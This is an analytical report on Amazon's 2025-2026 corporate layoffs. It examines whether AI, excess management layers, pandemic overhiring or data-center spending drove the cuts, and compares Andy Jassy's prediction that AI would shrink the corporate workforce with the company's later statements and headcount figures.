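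These accounts fit what the two senior employees told KUOW in January, that managers expected AI to make up for missing colleagues. They also fit Bloomberg Law's description of managers being able to make cuts immediately or three months later. If AI had made particular jobs unnecessary, each team's cuts would probably follow its own progress with the tools. A manager who can choose between two dates is more likely trying to meet a number that someone has already set. Still, that number could have come from expected AI savings, a budget or a plan to remove layers of management.

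The letter's signers were unnamed, ranged from IT support technicians to cashiers at Amazon's Whole Foods grocery chain, and made up less than 0.1% of the company's workforce. People who are angry about AI are also more likely to sign a letter about it. Employees who stay after a layoff often end up with more work, whatever caused the layoff, and managers in 2025 would naturally suggest using AI to handle it, even if nobody had mentioned AI when the company decided whom to lay off.

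A staffing plan from before the cuts that assumed, for example, a 10% gain from AI would show that Amazon expected the gain before it cut jobs. No such plan has become public, so cutting jobs in anticipation of AI gains remains plausible for some teams but unproven for the company as a whole.

### Could the cuts help pay for data centers?

Amazon expected capital expenditure of about $125 billion in 2025. Jassy put the 2026 figure at $220 billion, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on a podcast interview.

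Amazon has not published what the 30,000 jobs cost, so any comparison needs a guess at the average. If each cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits, equipment and office space, the sum is:

**30,000 jobs × $250,000 = $7.5 billion a year**

| Assumed yearly cost per job | Yearly saving | Share of 2026 capital expenditure | Share of the increase since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $4.5 billion | 2.0% | 4.7% |
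| $250,000 | $7.5 billion | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| $350,000 | $10.5 billion | 4.8% | 11.1% |

On the middle assumption, the cuts would pay for about twelve days of Amazon's investment in 2026. Even that estimate is too high, because it assumes that all 30,000 people left and that Amazon hired nobody to replace them. It also ignores severance, which would come to about $3.9 billion, or roughly half of the first year's saving, if both rounds cost as much per job as October's seems to have. Amazon also pays its office staff partly in shares, which don't use cash.

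The $7.5 billion saving looks more important when compared with Amazon's free cash flow, the money it had left over. That was $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025, so the saving would have increased it by half. In the podcast, Jassy acknowledged that rapid investment holds down free cash flow in the early years, though he expected very good returns later.

The $7.5 billion also looks larger in the profit figures, because companies spread the cost of buildings and machines over the years they expect to use them. If Amazon's investments last ten years on average, $220 billion of spending reduces profit by $22 billion a year, and $7.5 billion would offset about a third of that. Ten years is a rough guess. Jassy put the life of data center buildings at 30 years, but servers age much faster.

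Amazon therefore had a financial reason to cut staff, even though layoffs could not have covered the cost of its data centers. It is harder to say whether Amazon acted on that reason. Many of the people it laid off were experienced and presumably expensive, and GeekWire noted that October's cuts hit the gaming division, which is not central to Amazon's plans for AI. A company short of cash might make the same cuts, but so might one that wanted fewer layers of management or had lost interest in games.

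### Causes the evidence cannot separate

Expected AI gains and too many layers of management are the hardest causes to tell apart. A manager may believe that eight people can do the work of ten because of AI, because the team was always too large, or both. Whatever the reason, the two people who leave appear in the WARN notice, and their former colleagues get the same goals and the same advice to use AI.

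A need for money is also hard to separate from expected gains from AI, because both can contribute to the same cuts. Finance staff might lower a budget to pay for data centers, and managers might accept it because they think AI will cover the shortfall. Neither would then be the sole cause of the layoffs, since Amazon might have kept the jobs if either had been missing.

Amazon could narrow down the cause of the cuts because it knows how much each team used AI beforehand, how fast the team worked and whom it later hired. If teams with large measured gains from AI lost more people than similar teams without such gains, and did not refill the jobs, that would be good evidence that AI had reduced the need for workers. If the size of the cuts instead tracked the number of management layers in each team, the company's own explanation would look much stronger.

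## What have Jassy and Galetti said about AI and jobs since the cuts?

In 2026 Jassy and Galetti said very little about how many office workers Amazon will need, though they talked a lot about what AI can do. Jassy kept predicting that AI would take over work people do today, but in his best-known statements of the year he neither repeated nor withdrew his June 2025 forecast that Amazon's total corporate workforce would shrink in the next few years.

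### The April letter to shareholders

Jassy's annual letter came out on 9 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026), ten weeks after Galetti announced the January round. Much of the letter, which is on Amazon's website, is about AI. Jassy wrote that AI would reinvent every customer experience and defended a plan to spend about $200 billion on capital expenditure that year, but he did not forecast fewer corporate jobs.

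In a passage on culture, Jassy wrote that Amazon had flattened its organization over the past year mainly to operate like "the world's biggest startup." He said he was pleased that decisions and delivery had become faster. He gave no figures for either. In the June 2025 memo he had called AI a catalyst for the start-up idea, but here he explained the flattening without mentioning AI.

Shareholders would presumably have liked to hear that AI would lower Amazon's labor costs, especially after free cash flow fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $11 billion in 2025. Jassy had the chance to tell them this but didn't. That counts a little against the theory that he made the prediction mainly to please Wall Street, though after 30,000 job cuts he may just have wanted to avoid more headlines about AI replacing people.

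### Galetti on writing code with AI

On 25 August, Galetti (2026) described in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* how she built a family calendar app and then, on a flight to Seattle, a program to collect entries for a staff competition. The competition required no technical background, and more than 1,500 people in her department took part. She had since written over 100,000 lines of code with AI.

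Galetti told employees that the more they use AI tools, the more they will realize "they're expanding what you're capable of, not replacing it". The word "it" refers to what employees are capable of, not to their jobs. A company can give every employee new abilities and still need fewer employees.

One of Galetti's examples is a labor saving of the kind Jassy predicted. An employee automated a process that took nearly four hours by hand and now takes one second, which saves tens of thousands of hours a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, 20,000 hours equals the work of ten full-time employees. Galetti did not say what the people who used to run the process are doing now. She also praised Aza, an internal assistant that answers questions about benefits, pay and leave. Human resources staff would otherwise answer many of those questions, and Amazon had cut human resources jobs in both rounds.

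The article also promotes a $2.5 billion program to prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work. That is about $50 a person, for more than thirty times as many people as Amazon employs. The program mostly educates the public, including schoolchildren, so it is weak evidence of how Amazon will treat office workers whose jobs AI makes unnecessary.

Galetti's article is about what employees can do with AI. She does not discuss the size of the workforce, so she neither repeats nor disputes Jassy's prediction.

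### Jassy at Harvard

Jassy was more direct at Harvard Business School on 17 September. He told the audience that AI agents would be doing "a lot of jobs that humans are doing today" (Pazzanese, 2026, *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO*). He added that there would still be jobs for people, many of whom would do critical reasoning and decide what to build, and that "all sorts of new jobs" nobody had thought of yet would arise.

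This repeats the less controversial half of the June memo, where Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people for some jobs and more for others. If anything, he put the first part more strongly this time, since in June he had written only of "some of the jobs". But he was talking to business students about work in general, and he did not say whether the losses would outweigh the gains. In June he had expected a net loss of corporate jobs at Amazon.

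### The October podcast

Jassy came closest to repeating his June 2025 prediction in an interview released on 23 October on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz hosted the episode.

*Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says young people can't run away from AI* (Fore, 2026) quotes, in English, Jassy's advice to young people. He said they should use AI a lot, but that businesses would still need "human judgment and ingenuity". The passage on jobs appears in two Chinese versions, which differ enough that Jassy's exact words are uncertain.

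The shorter version, 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), is an edited selection from the interview. In it, Jassy expects the number of people in traditional, routine jobs at large companies to keep falling. In the longer version, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he expects the same work to take fewer people than it does today. He says people will still be necessary, but Amazon will not add as many as it used to as the business grows. He also says teams will be smaller and their members will work across several functions, because models can do 80% of the work.

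Both versions repeat the claim that some of today's jobs will need fewer people. The longer version's remark about growth may soften the rest of the prediction. A company that doubles its business with 20% more staff needs fewer people than before for the same growth, but its workforce is still bigger. In June 2025, the prediction most naturally meant that Amazon would have fewer office workers than it had then. If the translation is accurate, Jassy was now also describing a workforce smaller than it would have been without AI. However, this is weak evidence that his forecast changed, because it rests on one translated sentence and he was not asked to restate the forecast.

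### Six engineers in 76 days

Jassy's evidence for smaller teams was a project at Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Bedrock had grown so fast that it needed a new inference engine, the software that runs the models when customers send requests. Jassy had also described the project in his April letter, writing that a team of 40 would normally have needed about a year, but "six very skilled engineers" using Kiro built the engine in 76 days.

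The labor involved, counted in calendar days, is:

**actual: 6 people × 76 days = 456 person-days**

**estimate: 40 people × 365 days = 14,600 person-days**

The estimate is about 32 times the actual figure, but people at Amazon have given different estimates. AWS's *Agentic AI that moves as fast as you do* gives 30 developers, and GeekWire reported 30 developers for 12 to 18 months. Liguori (2026), a senior AWS engineer who works on Kiro, used 18 months in the conference talk *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*.

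| Estimate | Person-days | Multiple of 456 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people for 12 months | 10,950 | 24 |
| 40 people for a year | 14,600 | 32 |
| 30 people for 18 months | 16,425 | 36 |

Nobody built the engine the old way, so all three multiples depend on a guess about how long that would have taken. They also depend on how one counts the days. If the six people worked every day for 76 days, and the 40 people would have worked a normal 250 days a year, Jassy's multiple drops from 32 to 22.

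Liguori explained why other teams could not simply copy the result. Two of the six held the rank of distinguished engineer, and the group included some of Amazon's strongest experts in the field. They were also building something new, whereas most programmers work on existing software. The original estimate covered moving customers and models to the new engine as well as building it, so the two jobs being compared were not the same size. Liguori herself cited an improvement of up to 20 times, based on an assessment of commits (saved changes to the code).

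The six worked separately from the team that ran the existing service, and the 456 person-days don't include the work of keeping Bedrock running. Jassy also chose to tell shareholders about this project because it went unusually well.

The team of 40 was only an estimate, so Amazon avoided assigning or hiring 34 more people, and the example doesn't show job losses either. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of AI agents, told GeekWire in June that work that once took 30 to 40 people now takes six to eight. In his division, however, the same number of people were taking on more projects. Employees angry about the June 2025 memo had argued for using AI this way.

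### What other teams gained

Prime Video tried a shorter experiment with six engineers. Liguori reported that after a ten-day sprint, the forecast for finishing their project fell from 90 weeks to 24. The engineers had few meetings and didn't have to respond to breakdowns, and a senior colleague had spent three weeks beforehand dividing the work into small, detailed tasks. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* describes what seems to be the same sprint and attributes the improvement to three factors, each worth a gain of 1.5 times. One is uninterrupted focus, which a team can have without AI.

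In a better test, Amazon's stores business observed 50 ordinary teams for most of a year as they worked on existing software, and measured how quickly they released changes to customers. Half the teams sped up by less than three times, while the other half had a median gain of 4.5 times, with some exceeding ten.

Amazon advertises the 4.5 figure as the median gain for teams that reorganized their work around AI. That is the median of the better half of the 50 teams, or about the 75th percentile of the whole group, so roughly three-quarters of the teams gained less. Teams were not randomly assigned to reorganize, and those that did may have been better run to begin with. Almost every team that Liguori's colleagues interviewed slowed down at first, while it prepared its code and tools for AI agents.

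Jassy's 80% figure is close to the result for these better teams. If models do 80% of the work and checking it takes no extra time, one person can produce as much as five. The Bedrock multiple of 32 would require models to do about 97% of the work.

Even a huge gain in programming would reach only part of the corporate workforce, which includes lawyers, recruiters and marketers. If software development is a share *p* of all office work and AI makes it *s* times as productive, the labor needed for the same output is:

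**labor still needed = (1 − p) + p ÷ s**

If *p* is a quarter, which is a guess, a gain of 4.5 times would reduce the labor needed by 19%, and a gain of 32 times would reduce it by 24%. The Bedrock result adds little because the other three-quarters of the work still takes as much labor as before.

Still, 19% of 350,000 office workers is about 68,000 jobs, more than twice as many as Amazon cut in the two rounds. Programming gains alone could make Jassy's prediction come true if every team matched the better ones in the pilot and Amazon wanted no more software than before. Neither seems likely soon, because Amazon was still trying to extend the approach to its next 2,000 teams in 2026, and Sivasubramanian's division was using the time it saved to build more.

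Faster programming also doesn't remove other delays. Liguori described products that once took 9 to 12 months to build and now take one or two. If managers need two months to approve the idea and two more to approve the launch, a product whose build time fell from 12 months to two would take six months in total, down from 16. Customers would get it less than three times as fast, even though building it is six times as fast.

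### The guideline for software engineers

On 27 October, four days after the podcast, Amazon published a memo about its new role guideline for software engineers. Neither Jassy nor Galetti wrote it. A distinguished engineer in the stores business introduced the memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The memo told engineers that AI "will be at the center of software engineering practice" and that those who do not learn to use it risk being left behind.

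Amazon's senior engineers nevertheless decided not to define the job by AI use. They want managers to judge engineers by long-term results for customers and the business. They called measures such as AI usage or the number of code changes "deeply flawed", though they had found that these currently correlate well with results. Trying to raise such numbers can increase costs and make software needlessly complex. Nine months earlier, two employees had told KUOW that managers were tracking how often each person used AI.

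The guideline covers how engineers should work and is compatible with a smaller or a larger staff. But it clearly rests on the assumption that Amazon will keep employing engineers whose judgment matters.

The memo also acknowledges that the results that matter are "difficult to measure, and hard to isolate from other trends". If Amazon's best engineers have trouble isolating what AI contributes to a team's results, its executives probably can't say precisely how many jobs AI has made unnecessary, even with data that outsiders lack.

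### The October earnings call

Jassy spoke to investors again on 29 October, almost a year after telling them that the October 2025 cuts were not AI-driven, "not right now, at least". Press reports of the call focused on growth and spending. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) led with Jassy's view that Bedrock could become as large as AWS's main computing service.

*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the call by 鲍, puts free cash flow over the previous twelve months at minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon also expected capital expenditure to rise significantly in 2027. The pressure to save money was therefore much greater than when Jassy described the first cuts as "not really financially driven". He said Amazon could afford the investment.

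He also expected AWS sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double them in two years. Unless sales per employee also nearly doubled, AWS would need more people in 2028 than it has now, even if its agents took over many tasks. It would not need twice as many, because much of the growth comes from adding chips and buildings.

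## Do the prediction and the culture explanation contradict each other?

Jassy predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce, but in October he told investors that the first large cut was "not even really AI-driven". Some critics concluded that he had changed his story. Scott Dylan, founder of the technology investment fund NexaTech Ventures, told Quartz (2026) that Jassy "initially linked Amazon's cuts to AI, then walked it back". The New York Times also wrote that he had walked back the connection, in an article that ran in the Oman Observer as *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (2026). The word "now" in Gizmodo's headline, *Amazon CEO Now Says AI Is Not Responsible for Recent Layoffs*, suggests the same change.

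Dylan gets the order of events wrong. In June, the October cuts were still four months away, so Jassy had no cuts to link to AI. He would have reversed himself only if he had first said that AI caused those cuts and then denied it.

The delivery company UPS came much closer than Amazon to contradicting itself in early 2024. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make the largest layoffs in its history possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected AI to those same layoffs, according to Fortune (2024).

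### The statements side by side

Amazon gave its latest explanation in December 2026, when it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs. Spokesperson Brad Glasser said the company had adjusted some teams to be "best set up to move fast" (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*). Despite the article's headline, the quoted statement does not mention AI.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it covers |
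|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy | Efficiency gains from AI will reduce the corporate workforce | The next few years |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti | Amazon is removing layers and bureaucracy, and needs to be leaner because AI lets companies innovate faster | The October round |
| 28 October 2025 | Kelly Nantel, spokesperson | AI is not the reason for the "vast majority" of the cuts | The October round |
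| 30 October 2025 | Jassy | The cuts are about culture and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" | The October round |
| 28 January 2026 | Galetti | Amazon is removing layers and bureaucracy (no mention of AI) | The January round |
| About 1 February 2026 | Amazon, by email | AI is not the reason for the "vast majority" of the cuts | The January round |
| 17 September 2026 | Jassy | AI agents will do many of today's jobs, and new jobs will arise | No period given |
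| Early December 2026 | Brad Glasser, spokesperson | New team structures will help Amazon move fast | The December cuts |

### How all of these can be true

Jassy predicted that the total corporate workforce would shrink over several years, while he and the spokespeople denied that AI was the reason for particular cuts. Both can be true. For example, a retailer might expect to close stores over the next few years because of online shopping, then close two because their leases ran out. It could truthfully say that online shopping was not the reason for those two closures and still expect it to lead to others.

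Jassy's October answer is also unsurprising given the timing. If "the next few years" means three to five, only 7% to 12% of that time had passed when Amazon announced the October layoffs. Jassy had written in June that many of the AI agents he was counting on did not exist yet. He may well have expected most of their effect on jobs to come later, which is consistent with the "not right now, at least" in his answer.

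The phrase "vast majority" is also consistent with AI having eliminated some jobs in both rounds, and those cuts could have been the start of the reduction Jassy predicted.

Jassy did not contradict himself, because he neither withdrew the prediction nor attributed the October round to AI. When he spoke at Harvard in September 2026, he still expected agents to do "a lot of jobs that humans are doing today", Pazzanese reported.

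### Problems with separating AI from culture

The claim that culture and AI were separate explanations is harder to defend, because Galetti cited AI in October when explaining why Amazon needed fewer layers. If AI made the company reorganize sooner or more drastically, it was one of the causes of the cuts.

The software company HubSpot put both ideas in one letter to employees. Its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, wrote that about 660 layoffs were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies", but also that the company's shift to an AI-focused strategy meant it needed to "move faster", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. The two statements are compatible because AI had changed what HubSpot wanted to do, but had not taken over the work of those 660 people. Amazon's explanation has the same two parts, but they looked like rival accounts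 because Galetti gave the part about AI and speed, while a spokesperson and then Jassy gave the denial.

Jassy attributed the cuts to a change that he had expected AI to speed up. In the June memo, he called AI "a substantial catalyst" for running Amazon like a start-up. In October, he told investors that Amazon's leaders were committed to operating like the world's largest start-up, which "means removing layers", as CRN quoted him.

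Jassy wrote that AI "will be" a catalyst, so he may have meant that it would help later. He had also wanted Amazon to work like a start-up, with fewer layers, since at least September 2024, when he hardly mentioned AI. These are good reasons to think the prediction and the culture explanation don't contradict each other, but "it's culture" was still an incomplete answer to a question about AI and headcount.

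A company that expects AI to save labor may also cut jobs before AI saves any. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told The New York Times that companies were announcing layoffs because they expected AI to take over the jobs, "but it hasn't happened yet". He was talking about companies that openly credited AI. If Amazon cut jobs for the same reason without saying so, Jassy's "not right now" would be true in that AI was not yet doing the work, but it would leave out an important reason for the decision.

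However, savings that a company expects over several years are a better reason to slow hiring than to lay people off. If one in ten of Amazon's 350,000 office workers left each year, the company could shrink by 30,000 in a little over ten months by not replacing them, and it would pay no severance. But Amazon can't choose who leaves, and Reuters' sources said that fewer people had quit than the company had hoped. Some managers may have cut jobs early because they expected AI to help, but neither Jassy nor Galetti said so.

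### What Amazon told New York State

Amazon's other explanations don't match perfectly either. WIRED's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* reported in February 2026 that Amazon had given "economic" as the reason on its New York layoff notices. Amazon told the state's labor department that it no longer needed workers it had hired to meet the pandemic surge in online shopping.

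Jassy had said that the October round was "not really financially driven". The two statements are compatible, since "economic" is one of 17 options on a form and need not mean that Amazon was short of money. But having more people than the work requires is a different problem from having so many layers that decisions take too long. A company can make decisions quickly and still have too many employees, and it might remove layers by turning managers into individual contributors instead of cutting jobs.

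Rapid growth can cause both overhiring and excess layers, and Jassy told investors that it had left Amazon with "a lot more people" and "a lot more layers". So Amazon did not contradict itself, but its executives emphasized layers in public, while the company gave the state the simpler explanation that it had overhired.

### Would Amazon rather credit AI or deny its role?

Critics of AI-washing think companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to impress investors. Molly Kinder, a senior research fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The New York Times that an executive who credits AI appears to be at the cutting edge and to have found savings, and that investors like that message much more than "the business is ailing". Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University's business school made a similar point to Quartz, adding that the excuse is hard to disprove because AI's real effects are complex.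 The research firm Forrester found in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI applications ready to fill the roles, according to the Oman Observer.

This criticism does not fit Amazon's explanations of the two rounds very well. Amazon blamed excess layers and pandemic hiring, which are close to the management mistakes that AI-washing is supposed to hide. Dylan still used Amazon as an example of AI-washing, while praising the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML for its honesty. ASML's finance chief had said that 1,700 job cuts were meant to reduce layers and let engineers do their work. Jassy gave nearly the same explanation, and the main difference in Dylan's account is what Jassy had said earlier about AI.

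The June memo is more open to criticism because in it Jassy publicly said that AI would let Amazon manage with fewer people. But Amazon did not use that prediction as an excuse for the later layoffs.

Other observers think companies have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the human resources firm Onwards HR, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had already warned that employers' reluctance to admit such layoffs could defeat the purpose of New York's disclosure rule. WIRED raised the possibility that employers in the state, including Amazon, were avoiding the disclosure question. Gene Munster had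 made a similar argument about Jassy in January.

Fortune described the resulting behavior in 2024 as an "AI two-step". Companies show investors that AI helps them do more with less, but avoid linking it directly to job cuts so as not to frighten people. For Amazon, those people included the employees who signed the open letter about its use of AI and the senators who wrote to Bezos and Jassy. Among customers, some shoppers might dislike a company that replaces its staff with software, but businesses considering Amazon's AI services might be impressed.

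However, Jassy volunteered the June prediction and said much the same at Harvard about jobs in general, so he was clearly not hiding his view that AI can replace human labor. He may still have been more guarded about particular layoffs.

Critics can say that Amazon is courting investors if it credits AI and avoiding a backlash if it denies AI's role. Neither motive shows that a statement is false, because people often have something to gain from telling the truth.

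A motive does make a statement weaker evidence. Suppose Amazon would deny AI's role with a probability of 90% if AI really was not the cause, and 60% if it was. Someone who started out thinking that the two possibilities were equally likely would then put the chance that AI was not the cause at:

**0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%**

These probabilities are invented, but anyone who thinks Amazon would often have issued the denial anyway should be only slightly moved by it.

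### How other companies have credited AI

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was much more explicit. He said in September 2025 that he had laid off 4,000 workers because AI meant he needed "less heads", according to The Daily Upside. Amazon has not made a similar statement about either round of layoffs.

HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, made a forecast more like Jassy's. On a call with investors in November 2025, he linked the company's plans for AI to as many as 6,000 job cuts in the coming years. His forecast is easier to check than Jassy's because it includes a number.

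Microsoft has openly cited its rising AI investments as one reason for its layoffs, Grace L. reported. Spending on AI could lead to layoffs even if AI had not saved Microsoft any work. Amazon rejects this explanation for its own layoffs, although The New York Times wrote that most analysts believe it. Microsoft had earlier maintained that AI was not behind its May 2025 cuts. As with Jassy, Microsoft's two statements don't contradict each other if they are about different layoffs or different ways that AI can lead to them.

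Pinterest's reasons included moving resources to AI and hiring people who are good with the technology, according to O'Brien's report in the Daily Herald. A company can hire such people without needing fewer employees overall.

Even an explicit attribution to AI can be doubtful. O'Brien noted that the travel company Expedia had given a message similar to Pinterest's, but the 162 technology workers it cut in Seattle included machine-learning scientists. Home Depot said that AI and automation were not behind its loss of 800 corporate roles, which it attributed to "speed, agility" and serving customers. Amazon's explanation was similar, but its denial covered only the "vast majority" of the jobs.

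Schloetzer suggested that companies should give investors a breakdown of job cuts by cause. In his example, a company that eliminates 500 positions attributes about 150 of the cuts to automation in specific back-office functions and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. Amazon may have such a breakdown, since it referred to a "vast majority", but it has not published one.

### What the words alone can settle

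Jassy did not contradict his prediction when he denied that AI was behind the October layoffs, because the prediction had a time frame and he qualified the denial with "not right now, at least". But the denial was narrower than many headlines made it seem, since Jassy and Galetti had both described AI as a reason to run Amazon with a leaner organization.

Amazon's statements alone cannot show whether it gave its real reasons. Its executives could have said the same things whether they sincerely blamed layers of management or wanted to hide AI's role.

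Jassy's two positions will become harder to reconcile as time passes. By December 2026, about 30% to 50% of a three-to-five-year period had passed, and Amazon was still attributing its cuts to the structure of its teams. If it continues to do so until the period ends, Jassy's only basis for claiming that AI reduced the workforce will be the people Amazon did not hire or replace.

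## Has Amazon's corporate workforce shrunk as predicted?

Amazon very probably has fewer office workers than it had in June 2025, when Jassy predicted that AI would reduce their number. A rough estimate is a drop of 15,000 to 41,000 people, or 4% to 12% of the usual figure of 350,000 corporate employees. The range is wide because Amazon confirms many of its layoffs but does not publish its corporate headcount or how many office workers it hires. The estimate includes changes from all causes, not just AI.

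### The total went up

Amazon's total number of employees has risen since the prediction. Amazon (2026) reported 1,546,000 employees for the end of June 2025, two weeks after Jassy's memo, and 1,595,000 a year later.

| End of | All employees | Change over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,546,000 | −14,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,578,000 | +32,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,576,000 | −2,000 |
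| March 2026 | 1,575,000 | −1,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,595,000 | +20,000 |

Amazon's total workforce grew by 49,000, or 3%, in a year that included both large rounds of layoffs. That does not refute Jassy's prediction, because about 1.2 million of these employees work outside the offices, mostly in warehouses and delivery. A 1% change in that group is 12,000 people, nearly as many as Amazon cut in the October round.

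If the corporate workforce shrank by 30,000 over the year, the rest of the company grew by 79,000, or 6.6%. If the corporate workforce stayed the same size, the rest grew by 49,000, or 4.1%. Either is plausible for a company that sold 15% more items in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so total headcount isn't enough to determine whether the corporate workforce shrank.

Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States in late 2026, up from 250,000 the year before, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The increase of 50,000 is larger than both rounds of corporate layoffs combined. Amazon's reported employee total excludes temporary staff, so it presumably leaves out many of these workers.

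Layoffs can also take months to show up in Amazon's total headcount. Most US employees who were laid off had 90 days to look for another post, which ended on 26 January 2026 for the October round and 28 April for the January round. If Amazon counts people as employees during that time, few of the October group had left the total by the end of December, and few of the January group by the end of March. Most of both groups should have left it by the end of June, but the total rose by 20,000 that quarter.

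### Is there a better figure for the office staff?

Amazon has not published a newer figure for its corporate workforce than the 350,000 it gave in November 2022. GeekWire's co-founder, Todd Bishop, was still using that figure in October 2025, according to the Seattle television station KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off 84 employees in Seattle, Bellevue* (2025). Subtracting the two large rounds of layoffs gives 320,000, which would be a good estimate for 2026 only if the old figure was still right in mid-2025 and Amazon's other hiring and departures have since canceled out.

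The Puget Sound Business Journal, cited by KIRO 7, estimated Amazon's corporate workforce in Washington State at about 65,000 before the 2025 layoffs. Amazon cut 4,501 jobs there over the two rounds, or 6.9%. The worldwide share was 8.6%, so Amazon may have cut somewhat more heavily elsewhere. The comparison is rough, though, because the two headcounts come from different sources and years.

Amazon's accounts contain some indirect evidence that its corporate workforce shrank. General and administrative expenses, which include the pay of finance, legal and human resources staff, fell over the year. Share-based pay, which goes largely to office workers and managers, also fell.

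| Second quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and administrative expenses | $2,965 million | $2,788 million | −6% |
| Share-based pay: sales and marketing | $1,207 million | $845 million | −30% |
| Share-based pay: general and administrative | $542 million | $520 million | −4% |
| Share-based pay: technology and infrastructure | $3,655 million | $3,701 million | +1% |
| Share-based pay: whole company | $6,534 million | $6,038 million | −8% |

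One would expect these falls if Amazon had fewer office workers, especially since its sales over the previous twelve months were 16% higher than a year before. The 8% drop in share-based pay is close to the percentage of corporate jobs Amazon cut in the two rounds, but this may well be a coincidence, because the cost of share-based pay also depends on the share price when Amazon grants the shares and on how much of people's pay it gives in cash. It also falls when people leave before their shares are due. Administrative expenses include outside professional fees as well as pay.

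The technology row is the most surprising because software engineers were the largest group in the January layoff notice from Washington, yet the cost of shares for technology staff did not fall. Amazon may have replaced many of the engineers it laid off, or it may have fewer engineers and pay each one more, particularly if it is competing for AI specialists.

### Smaller cuts from July to December 2026

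Amazon made at least five smaller cuts after the January round.

| 2026 | Part of the company | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| July | Artificial general intelligence | Not disclosed |
| August | Corporate and warehouse jobs in Washington State | 121 |
| Early October | Retail | Hundreds, perhaps nearly 1,000 |
| 28 October | Devices and services | About 250 |
| 1 December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | Fewer than 1,000 |

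The July cut was in a group that builds large AI models. The group is named after artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI that could learn and apply knowledge as broadly as a person does. Amazon told Millward that it was concentrating on the projects that mattered most to customers to move faster on them, and that AI models remained among its most important work. Amazon cut these jobs because it changed its priorities in AI, and it did not suggest in its statement that AI had taken over the work.

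Some of the 121 jobs in Washington the following month were in warehouses, so they fall outside Jassy's prediction, which was about corporate staff. Schlosser found the largest group, 49 people, in an office building in Bellevue.

The October retail cut came during a two-day Amazon sale. It affected customer service, retail engineering and the teams that support independent sellers, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, GeekWire, 2026). The Indian news agency IANS put the cut at nearly 1,000 jobs in *Amazon lays off nearly 250 employees from devices and services division* (2026).

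Of the five, this one looks most like what Jassy predicted. In the June memo, he mentioned AI tools for both customer service and sellers. Better tools of this kind should leave fewer questions for employees to answer. But AI is only a possible cause. Amazon might instead have moved the work to another country or decided to give sellers less help.

The devices cut three weeks later mostly affected software developers, IANS reported. It followed the release of new Kindle e-readers and tablets, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026). A company may need fewer developers once a product is finished. Amazon said the cut would make the division more efficient and match its teams to its product plans, according to Kanchwala's *Amazon Lays Off About 250 Employees In Devices & Services Unit*. "More efficient" resembles the "efficiency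 gains" in Jassy's memo, but companies talked about efficiency when announcing layoffs long before generative AI.

Amazon confirmed the December cut after Reuters asked about it, and called it "a relatively small number of roles", according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it affected fewer than 1,000 workers. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) cites a compatible GeekWire figure of a few hundred, and reports that Amazon had not published an exact total or a breakdown.

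### Were the December cuts new?

On 2 November, Amazon filed a WARN notice for 95 jobs in Washington. *Filing* (Bishop, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, those jobs were part of the retail cuts Amazon had already announced. Adding the 95 to the October figure would therefore count the same people twice.

The December layoffs are separate from those in the November notice. KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) covers both but describes only the 95 jobs as "previously announced". A spokesperson told the station that Amazon had laid off the other employees on Tuesday 1 December. Betz also called the December cuts a new round.

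KIRO 7 reported that the people listed in the November notice were due to leave between 7 December 2026 and 25 January 2027, so few if any of them had left Amazon by the first days of December.

Amazon explained the July, devices and December cuts in terms of focus, product plans and team structure. It did not attribute them to AI doing people's work. EconoTimes recalled Jassy's prediction in its article on the December cuts but noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused them. Amazon's silence on AI doesn't show whether it played a small role.

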